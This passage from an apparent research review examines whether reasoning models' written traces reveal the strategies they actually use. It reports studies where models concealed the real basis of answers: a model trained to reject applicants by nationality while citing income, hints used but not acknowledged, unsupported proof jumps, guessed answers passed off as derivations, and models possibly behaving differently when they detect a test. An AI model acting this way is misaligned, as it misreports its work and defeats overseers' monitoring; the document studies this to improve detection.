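Under an outcome reward, a trace that omits the real basis for a correct answer gets the same reward as one that states it. Training therefore reinforces writing out the real steps only if doing so makes a correct answer more likely, which is not the case when the model can find the answer without written steps.

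Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to traces during RLVR. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a form of early-answer test, similar to TRACE:

CIR = average of D(pₖ, p) over all cuts

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of the trace, and p is the probability after the whole trace. D is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), which is 0 if they are the same. For the other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), a second model tries to answer from the trace alone, then from the trace and the question together. SR is the share of cases in which its two answers agree.

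They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. They then trained models to answer the same puzzles without a reasoning trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the models trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were about 18 points more accurate.

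Yu and colleagues suggest that on some tasks, such as rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model learned "shortcuts" that bypass step-by-step work. These may not be shortcuts in the sense used here, because a model could transform every grid correctly without writing out its steps. The experiment used a small model that could learn many of the tasks without a reasoning trace, so models that face harder problems may depend more on what they write.

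Developers can make traces more informative. On eight tasks with very low scores, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. Adding CIR or SR to the reward improved the traces without imitation, and it did not reduce accuracy. But rewarding a high CIR might teach a model to delay committing to an answer it already has, which would make CIR less useful for detecting shortcuts.

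### Text left over from training

In a preliminary experiment on loan applications, researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter chat model for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American one. After training, the model followed this rule on about 99.5% of new applications, but it wrote about income and job security and never gave nationality as a reason. When an applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, it called the gap minor for a Canadian but a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

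The researchers then kept the trace and changed only the nationality in the prompt. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following the trace. But when they made the model answer without a trace, it still applied the nationality rule most of the time, so it didn't need the trace to apply the rule.

One explanation is that some of the text is left over from training. GRPO strengthens every token in a successful attempt, including tokens that only happened to accompany the right answer. Other text may have been useful early on, before the model learned to find the answer without it. Once the text no longer affects the reward, outcome training does little to remove it. A penalty for length would remove some of it, but might also train the model to compress its reasoning into text that people can't follow.

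If this is right, a trace may partly describe how the model used to solve a problem. Somewhat similarly, the children who discovered canceling kept reporting addition and subtraction for a few trials after they had stopped calculating. The evidence for leftover text in large models is less direct. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics problems. Some of those steps may be leftovers, but others could be checks that found no mistake.

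The loan rule was also simple enough to apply without written reasoning. A strategy with many steps might be much harder to use without leaving signs in the trace.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Many researchers test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known study in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. When reinforcement learning increased the models' use of hints, they acknowledged using them less than 2% of the time. The last result is most relevant to shortcuts, because a leaked answer in a training problem is a hint that earns reward.

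Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed their answers. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on the scoring method. One method in Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models. By this method, models acknowledged 97.3% of the professor hints. When Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the figure was 53.9%. Young therefore argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that one number can capture.

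Some of the models that seemed to hide a hint may not have used it. Young counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, but models sometimes change their answers for other reasons. In one condition, Young only moved the wrong answer to first place, and 186 answers switched to it. With the weakest written hint, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, 650 answers switched, and the models didn't acknowledge the hint in about 420 of those cases. If as many as 186 of those switches were unrelated to the hint, they could account for over 40% of the apparent concealment.

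Newer models still follow hints. When researchers repeated the test in 2026 on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, every model sometimes switched to an incorrect hinted answer. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely acknowledged the hint, although the researchers could see only summaries of their traces. All 30 models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. Tests with incorrect hints may therefore overstate how openly models would acknowledge using a leaked correct answer.

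### The case that traces are still informative

A trace can omit the hint and still reveal much of the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) compared the hint test with other measures of faithfulness and found that, in some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed another measure. It also found that hints could change answers through the trace even when the model never mentioned them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information often influences the choices a model makes while reasoning. On this view, the written steps may be real even if the trace leaves out why the model took them, just as Maier's subjects could describe the pendulum but not the hint that had led them to it.

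Training a model to reason may make its trace a more accurate account of what influenced its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary language models did.

The most encouraging results come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR treats a trace as a scratchpad and tests whether a model can carry out the behavior of interest without one. It gave three models mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required calculation, such as adding 4 to the answer to a brainteaser. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing would rarely work.

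The researchers examined 21,272 traces involving clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. They found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. They also had OpenAI's o3 model read traces without seeing the clues and judge whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the solver had, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the traces from models that weren't given a clue. It still detected about 99% of cases when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning.

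This is strong evidence that traces reveal strategies with steps that a model has to write down. But the detection rate may be lower in ordinary training. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may also have made them discuss the clues more. The models with clues also could not solve their problems without them, while the other models could sometimes solve theirs. The detector may therefore have relied on reasoning that failed to reach the answer. A model that copies an answer it could also have derived would be harder to catch.

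The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. Models often reveal exploits that require exploration and several steps, but frequently use simple ones without mentioning them.

### Unsupported jumps in mathematics

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces without adding hints. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, changing the facts or the argument to fit the answer. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%.

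In another experiment, they examined solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. They kept only solutions with correct answers, identified the steps each argument depended on, and had a language model check each step against eight yes-or-no questions. They then reviewed by hand the steps that met all eight criteria for an unacknowledged illogical jump.

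One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried only one combination of values for n = 2. When that failed, it claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that n = 1 was the only possibility. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no argument that rules out larger values of n.

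In all three pairs of models tested, the reasoning model made such jumps less often than its ordinary counterpart. The jumps also appeared on a 2024 exam released after the models' training data ended, so having seen the problems before doesn't seem to fully explain them. They tended to recur on the same problems. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new solutions to problems with confirmed jumps, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% normally.

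The strongest models also labeled the steps illogical when asked about them separately. This doesn't prove that they had detected the problem while writing, since a person can also miss a gap and notice it later. The jumps show that the written argument did not justify the answer, but the model could have guessed it, remembered it or worked it out internally. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting a model's answer than for certifying it.

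### Classifying written solutions

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, come closest to coding a model's strategies as psychologists code children's. They define "solution hacking" by the role a method plays in a solution. A solution is a hack if it has the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the ability the problem is meant to test with a method that experts would not accept for that problem. They ask three questions:

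- Does the method replace an essential step of the problem?
- Does it bypass the ability that the problem tests, or just use that ability in a different way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that it fits some of the conditions?

Testing candidate answers can be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fit. This was a hack because the model never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. A solution to a problem about a different salt was acceptable because it derived an equation from the data before trying iron, then used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

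The table gives Ren and colleagues' categories and the percentage of hacks in each subject that fell into them.

| Category | What the solution does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Tries numbers where the problem calls for a derivation | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Enumeration | Goes through candidates without showing that the list is complete | 7.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
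| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula and fits or checks it | 44.0 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7 | 11.5 | 60.1 |
| Other | For example, solves a simpler problem | 6.7 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

These percentages are rough. When an expert and an early version of the automatic judge both labeled a solution a hack, the two assigned it the same category less than half the time.

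To develop and test the judge, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The experts classified 35.2% as hacks, but the researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an early version of the judge had flagged, so this figure does not estimate how common hacks are. In the final judge, three language models vote on each solution after seeing it and the problem, but not the correct answer.

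With this judge, the hack rate was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Part of the increase occurred because the tests on the two harder sets included weaker models. The rates for the strongest version in each model family were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

All these rates include solutions with wrong answers, although Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack requires a correct answer. The share of correct answers that came from hacks is more relevant to whether accuracy overstates ability. The table gives this share for some of the models on the two harder sets.

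| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers judged to be hacks | Accuracy without hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini overtake it when solutions judged to be hacks don't count as correct. This comparison somewhat favors Gemini, which was one of the three judges and could not vote on its own solutions. A Gemini solution counted as a hack only if both other judges voted that it was, while two votes out of three were enough for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3.

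### How reliable are the labels?

Only one expert labeled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The experts rechecked their own labels, which can catch slips but not differences of opinion about what a problem is meant to test. They also found wrong reference answers or impossible conditions in about 3% of the problems.

The automatic judge found 61% of the hacks that the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. In this sample, the experts considered 63 of the 95 flagged solutions to be hacks, so about a third of the judge's flags were wrong. The judge was much less reliable than the best coding of children's arithmetic. Its agreement with experts, after allowing for chance, was about 0.55 on the examples used to develop it, compared with 0.948 between children's reports and an observer.

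Ren and colleagues call their hack rates lower bounds because the judge missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged. But with the error rates above, the judge would overstate the rate for any model with fewer than about 30% real hacks among its solutions, because it would wrongly flag more solutions than it missed. However, an estimate that corrected for how the researchers chose the sample raised the early judge's rates for three strong models, for example from about 13% to 22% in physics. The judge therefore probably undercounts hacks overall, but its rate for any one model could be too high.

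Some of the methods Ren and colleagues reject also seem legitimate. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended derivation and showed only that its candidate matched the product. But matching the product proves the answer if the six numbers are prime, because every whole number has only one prime factorization. The method also works for other products of six consecutive primes, so it is not a shortcut in the sense used here. It is a hack only if the problem was meant to test something other than finding the primes.

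Recalling a familiar compound and checking one number will fail whenever another familiar compound also fits. Ren and colleagues' label covers both strategies like this one, which would fail on other problems, and strategies that work but don't use the ability an examiner had in mind. A researcher would have to test a strategy on new problems to tell which kind it is.

### Telling a model to derive its answer

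Ren and colleagues also tried to prevent hacks by changing the instructions. In the strictest version, they told the model to name its method first, avoid searching and guessing, and label each key step as derived or guessed. If it could not complete a derivation, it had to say so instead of answering.

On a challenging set of mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues' strongest instruction reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, while accuracy without hacks fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. Models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts. That is fair, but 6 of the 13.3 points lost came from answers with support that the judge would have accepted, so the instruction also suppressed a good deal of sound work. On a broader set of problems from all three subjects, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and accuracy without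 hacks from 34.7% to 31.3%.

If the models could have derived the answers they had been guessing, accuracy without hacks should have risen. It rose from 51.9% to 56.2% on competition mathematics with a milder instruction to prove that the answer was the only possible one. On the hardest problems it stayed about the same or fell, which suggests that models guessed mainly because they couldn't derive the answers, much as GPT-5-nano listed individual trains when it couldn't find a rule.

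The instruction is similar to a no-choice condition, in which a child must use one strategy, but it gives the experimenter less control because a model can still guess an answer internally and then write a derivation to fit it. Ren and colleagues also based the instruction and the judge on the same expert labels, so the instruction described fairly precisely what the judge would check for. Some of the fall in hacks may have occurred because models presented their work differently.

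The judge classifies what a model wrote, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release their reasoning models' raw traces, so for those models the judge could at best read a solution or summary written for other people. A model may have derived a formula in its hidden trace and then stated it without the derivation, or guessed an answer and then written a convincing proof.

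Even a detailed account of the work can be false. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The early judge believed it, but an expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1,867. A model's admission that it took a shortcut is more credible. When asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, a model abandoned its analysis, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and wrote "I've seen this". It would have had little reason to write that if it had derived the shape.

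## Combining the measures to classify each answer

Early answers, error patterns and reasoning traces can each mislead a researcher, but for different reasons. They will rarely all mislead on the same attempt, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. Siegler and Stern relied on this when they combined solution times, video recordings and reports to detect canceling that children had not yet described.

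Combining tests helps most when shortcuts are rare. In the earlier example of 36 shortcuts among 4,000 attempts, only 8% of a test's warnings were correct. If a researcher adds a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are independent of the first's, both tests will flag the same 29 or so shortcuts and about 40 of the other attempts, so 42% of their joint warnings will be correct. A third such test raises the figure to 87%. If all three tests make their mistakes on the same attempts, however, it stays at 8%.

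Weighting each result by how strongly it favors one strategy over another is better than requiring every test to agree. Requiring three tests to agree would miss about 10 of the 36 shortcuts, and it would give a test that barely separates the strategies as much weight as one that separates them almost perfectly.

### From evidence to probabilities

Bayes' rule does this weighing:

P(strategy | evidence) ∝ P(strategy) × P(evidence | strategy)

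P(strategy) is the prior, the probability of the strategy before the researcher looks at the attempt. P(evidence | strategy) is the likelihood, how often an attempt that uses the strategy would produce this evidence. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The researcher multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate strategy, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. Kleiman-Weiner (2018) applies the same rule to games, where the evidence is how the other players behave.

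With a solution time, an answer and a report, the rule becomes

P(strategy | time, answer, report) ∝ P(strategy) × P(time | strategy) × P(answer | strategy) × P(report | strategy)

For a reasoning model, an early-answer score can replace the time, and a coded trace can replace the report.

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the measures are independent once the strategy is known, meaning that among attempts that use the same strategy, one measure doesn't help to predict another. Latent class analysis relies on the same assumption about answers to different problems. The measures can still be correlated across all attempts. For example, children who count take longer and also say that they counted, but this correlation doesn't violate the assumption if the strategy fully explains it.

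### Methods from decision psychology

For over 20 years, psychologists who study decisions have used likelihoods to identify people's strategies. In a typical task, a person uses recommendations from four advisers, some more reliable than others, to decide which of two products is better. The person might follow the most reliable adviser who prefers one of the products ("take-the-best"), count the recommendations ("equal weights"), or add up the recommendations, weighted by each adviser's reliability ("weighted adding").

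In 2003, Bröder and Schiffer proposed a method that picks the strategy under which a person's choices are most likely. It assumes that the person follows one strategy throughout and makes mistakes at a constant rate:

L = Π C(nⱼ, kⱼ) × (1 − ε)^kⱼ × ε^(nⱼ − kⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of problems of type j, kⱼ is the number of choices that match the strategy's prediction, and ε is the error rate. C(nⱼ, kⱼ) is the number of ways to pick kⱼ problems out of nⱼ, and Π means that one multiplies the results for all the types. If a strategy predicts guessing between the two products on some type, ε is 0.5 for that type.

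Assuming a constant error rate across problem types makes this method better than counting matches. Suppose two people each solve ten problems of each of two types, and both match take-the-best on 80% of the problems. One person matches on eight problems of each type, which gives a likelihood of 0.091. The other matches on all ten of one type and six of the other, which gives 0.009. The second person's mismatches are all on one type, so take-the-best explains their choices less well.

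Choices alone cannot separate strategies that predict the same choices. As Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, points out, weighted adding always agrees with take-the-best if each adviser counts for more than all the less reliable ones together. Glöckner therefore added decision times and confidence ratings. Take-the-best, for example, predicts slower decisions only when the most reliable adviser doesn't distinguish between the products, because the person then has to consult another. The method assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution around the averages a strategy predicts, and treats confidence similarly. The total likelihood is

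L(total) = L(choices) × L(times) × L(confidence)

A strategy that predicts differences in time or confidence needs extra parameters to set their size, which makes it easier to fit by chance. Glöckner corrects for this with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + ln(N) × (number of parameters)

where N is the number of independent observations. The strategy with the lowest BIC wins.

Glöckner tested the method on simulated people who each made 60 choices. The table shows how often the method identified the right strategy when these simulated people made mistakes on 25% of choices.

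| True strategy | Choices only | Choices, times and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 93% | 96% |
| Equal weights | 79% | 94% |
| Weighted adding | 88% | 96% |
| Guessing | 61% | 83% |

(With all three measures, "weighted adding" includes an intuitive process that weighs all the recommendations at once and predicts the same choices.)

Separating deliberate weighted adding from its intuitive counterpart was harder, because the two differ only in their predictions for time and confidence. The method separated them acceptably when the gap between the most extreme types of problem was at least one standard deviation. With smaller gaps, it usually misclassified the intuitive process as weighted adding, which predicts equal times and needs fewer parameters. The simulated data followed the method's assumptions, so real data would probably produce more mistakes.

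The method assigns one strategy to all of a person's choices, but a reasoning model may switch strategies between attempts. To classify a single answer, a researcher has to estimate the likelihoods from other attempts whose strategy is known.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on multiplication problems, some of which contain the answer disguised as a problem number. Earlier tests suggest that the model copies this number on 2% of attempts and calculates on the rest. A researcher asks it for 17 × 45, which is 765, but sets the problem number to 775 so that copying and calculating would give different answers. The model answers 775.

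This isn't conclusive, because a model could also get 775 by carrying an extra ten. A number such as 3 would rule out an ordinary arithmetic mistake, but the model might detect that 3 is impossible and calculate the answer instead.

The researcher then cuts the trace at several points, as in TRACE, but checks whether the model gives its final answer at each cut rather than whether it earns reward. The model already gives 775 at nearly every cut, so its early-answer score is high. Someone who codes the trace without seeing the other results finds that the written steps don't lead to 775.

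The researcher can measure how often calculation produces each result by using a comparison model trained without leaked numbers. The researcher can measure how often copying produces each result by telling the original model to copy, as in a no-choice condition. The rates below are invented.

| Evidence | Rate when calculating | Rate when copying | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| High early-answer score | 0.20 | 0.90 | 8% |
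| Answer of 775 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 27% |
| Steps don't lead to the answer | 0.20 | 0.80 | 8% |
| All three, if independent | 0.002 | 0.648 | 87% |

The last column starts from the prior of 2% and uses only the evidence in that row. For all three together, the calculation is

Copying: 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.01296

Calculating: 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.00196

Probability of copying: 0.01296 ÷ (0.01296 + 0.00196) = 0.87

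No single measure raises the probability above 27%, but together they make copying much more likely than calculation.

If the written steps had led to 775 through a visible slip, the probability of copying would have been 29%, even though two of the three measures would still have favored copying. The probability also depends on the prior, which is the share of attempts on which the model copies. If that share were 20%, the original evidence would give a probability of 99%. Researchers can estimate the prior by removing the cue from many problems.

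### When two measures fail together

The 87% figure is based on the assumption that a high early-answer score and an unsupported answer are unrelated among calculated attempts. But a model that calculates silently will often produce both, because it has the answer early and has little need to write correct steps. Suppose the model calculates silently on a fifth of its calculated attempts.

| Evidence | Written calculation | Silent calculation | All calculation |
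|---|---|---|---|
| High early-answer score | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Steps don't lead to the answer | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 0.25% | 64% | 13% |

Each measure still has a false alarm rate of 20%, as before. But both false alarms now occur together on 13% of calculated attempts, not on the 4% that independence implies. With this correction, the calculation becomes

Copying: 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.01296

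Calculating: 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.00637

Probability of copying: 0.01296 ÷ (0.01296 + 0.00637) = 0.67

The 87% estimate was therefore 20 percentage points too high, and the chance that the model had calculated the answer was 33% instead of 13%. The researcher would not have noticed the error by checking each measure's accuracy separately.

Treating silent calculation as a separate strategy also gives a 67% probability of copying, with 32% for silent calculation and less than 1% for written calculation. The next test therefore needs to distinguish copying from silent calculation. Coding the trace again would not help much, since both strategies produce poor traces. It would be better to repeat the problem with several other false numbers and see whether the model's answers follow them.

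Glöckner considered a similar problem in people, who usually decide more slowly when they are less confident. Glöckner argues that this correlation is harmless if the strategies predict it, because the method needs independence only in the variation that remains after the predictions. That is correct, but the remaining variation may also be correlated. For example, a distracted person might be both slow and unsure on the same problem. Glöckner's simulations included the correlations that the strategies predict, but apparently not those caused by distraction.

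Two language models that judge the same trace are especially likely to make the same mistakes, because a well-written false justification could mislead both. Researchers can test for such problems by counting how often two signals occur together on attempts whose strategy is already known.

### Strategies missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the strategies on the list. If the true strategy is missing, one of the others will receive a high probability anyway.

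Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, measured how serious this can be. They simulated 1,000 people who compared two options one cue at a time and chose the first to collect three positive cues. They then applied a version of Bröder and Schiffer's method that did not have this strategy on its list. It wrongly classified 43% of them as using weighted adding and 42% as using take-the-best. In over 99% of cases, the usual measure of evidence favored the top-ranked strategy over the runner-up by more than 3 to 1.

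The mistake happened because the missing strategy made the same choices as the other two on two types of problem and guessed on the third. With a 10% rate of random errors, its choices differed from take-the-best's 10% of the time on the first two types and 50% of the time on the third. The average was 23%, below the 30% limit Glöckner recommends.

Moshagen and Hilbig recommend first checking whether each strategy fits the data at all, including whether its errors are spread evenly over the types of problem. In their simulations, this check correctly left unclassified 95.5% of the people who had used a strategy not on the list. It wrongly rejected only 6% to 10% of those who had used a listed strategy.

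A single answer has no pattern of errors to check, so the researcher needs an "other" class with its own prior. Suppose this class has a prior of 5% in the multiplication example, and the model answers 680. Calculation might produce 680 on 0.2% of attempts and copying on 0.1%. If strategies in the "other" class produced it on 2%, the probability of "other" would rise to about 35%.

Nobody can measure how often an unknown strategy would produce a particular answer, so the 35% is only a rough guide. The class is still useful for finding attempts that deserve a closer look. Since 680 is 17 × 40, a researcher who found several answers of this kind might suspect that the model ignores the last digit. The researcher could then add that strategy to the list with its own likelihood.

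### ConceptARC: grids and stated rules

Asking solvers to state their rule can reveal strategies that no researcher would have listed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, the fullest study so far to combine two measures of a model's strategy. They used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles in which a few pairs of grids demonstrate each rule. Each puzzle concerns one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, and the set has 480 test grids.

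The researchers tested three reasoning models released in 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each puzzle as an image or as text in which each color was a number from 0 to 9, and had to return a rule and a grid. For comparison, they used data from an earlier study in which people solved the puzzles as images.

The team sorted the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects.

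- Correct-intended rules fit the demonstrations and use the intended concept. Claude's rule was to remove the highest and lowest colored regions.
- Correct-unintended rules fit the demonstrations in some other way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two.
- Incorrect rules don't fit the demonstrations. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size.

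Four people independently classified 192 of the rules, and on average a pair agreed on 85% of them. This is reasonable for such a judgment, but some of the smaller differences between models could depend on who did the classifying.

The table gives results for models that used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code.

| Measure | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
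| Correct grids, text | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | not tested |
| Correct grids, images | 29.2% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 73% |
| Intended rules, images | 40.0% | 23.5% | 14.4% | not available |

On the text puzzles, o3 was slightly more accurate than people working from images. But it gave an unintended rule for 21% of its correct grids and an incorrect rule for another 6%. The combined share was about 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is slightly low because almost a fifth of the rules for people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises it to 9%, still well below the models' figures.

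Many unintended rules relied on the color numbers, which have no meaning in the puzzles. Others used a feature that happened to match the right answer. For example, to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked on the demonstrations but would fail on a slightly different stack.

With images, accuracy fell sharply, but all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. Accuracy alone would therefore understate how often the models found the intended rule from images and overstate it from text, where some correct grids came with other rules.

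The study's data also show that the stated rule helps predict whether the grid is correct. Combining each model's accuracy on the text puzzles with its mix of rules shows how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid.

| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Correct-unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |

Intended and unintended rules both fit the demonstrations, but the unintended ones failed much more often on the test grid. This suggests that many of them were shortcuts rather than unusual descriptions of a robust strategy. Difficulty may explain part of the difference, though, because unintended rules were most common for concepts such as three-dimensional stacking, on which the models also did poorly.

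The rule and the grid are not independent measures, because the model writes both in one answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they could judge, and they take this as evidence that the rules generally reflect the models' reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rule first, so a model could have written a rule and then followed it, whatever it had done in its hidden trace. It could also have found the grid another way and chosen a rule to fit. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the answers were consistent, but weaker evidence of how the models found them.

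A preliminary experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, provides evidence that doesn't depend on stated rules. Beger and colleagues replaced the color numbers in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". In two runs, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. A model that used only the arrangement of colors should have done equally well, unless the symbols were harder to read. They didn't test that possibility.

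The classifications also describe particular answers better than models. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The overall rates were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the grids. A model that produces the intended rule once may therefore produce a different kind of rule on its next attempt at the same grid.

### More test grids for each rule

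A correct-unintended rule can succeed on one test grid by luck. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) makes this less likely with a program that generates new puzzles, each with as many grids as a researcher wants. Its 1,600 puzzles, published in November 2026, each have three demonstrations and ten test grids.

Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open reasoning models tested, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Researchers who use one test grid per puzzle could therefore credit a model with many rules that it can't apply consistently.

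Occasional slips lower the 23% figure, as they lowered the stricter scores on Humanity's First Exam. A model that knows the rule and draws each grid correctly 95% of the time will get all ten right in only about 60% of puzzles. But if every grid had the same 63% chance of success, the model would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles rather than 23%. It therefore probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule or none for others.

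The follow-up doesn't show whether newer versions of o3, Gemini or Claude still use unintended rules, because it tested only open models and models that the researchers trained themselves. Its main results also come from grids, without an analysis of stated rules, so they can't show which rule a model followed when it solved six grids out of ten. Researchers could next ask models to write their rules as programs, then run those programs on hundreds of new grids to distinguish bad rules from good rules applied incorrectly.

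An experiment with a much smaller model suggests that partial rules arise partly because a few demonstrations can fit several rules. When Mondorf and colleagues trained the model on three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles, compared with 58% when they used 24 demonstrations. The additional demonstrations rule out more of the unintended rules that fit the first three, but they also give the model more practice.

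### Problems that more measures may not solve

A model's answer, trace and early answers all come from the same network, so training can change several measures at once. For example, longer checking can make the trace look more thorough and raise the early-answer score. The researcher should therefore estimate the likelihoods again after further training.

The risk is greater if the developer trains the model against one of the measures. In the multiplication example, suppose the developer penalizes traces whose steps don't lead to the answer. The model might stop copying, or it might keep copying and learn to write steps that appear to support the copied number. In the second case, 80% of copied answers and 80% of calculated answers could come with supporting steps, so the trace would no longer help distinguish copying from calculation.

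A researcher who used the old rates would treat supporting steps as strong evidence of calculation. With a high early-answer score and an answer of 775, the researcher would put the probability of copying at 29%, but the correct figure is 62% if the measures are independent. It is safer to keep at least one measure out of training and use it only to check the others. Even this measure may become less reliable, because training a model to satisfy one measure can affect its score on another.

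A model may also act differently when it detects signs of a test than it does in ordinary use. For example, it might notice a false problem number, infer that someone is checking for copying, and calculate with care. All the measures could then correctly show that it calculated on that attempt. The researcher would be wrong only to assume that it also calculates when it detects no signs of a test, and adding more measures to the same test would not correct this error.

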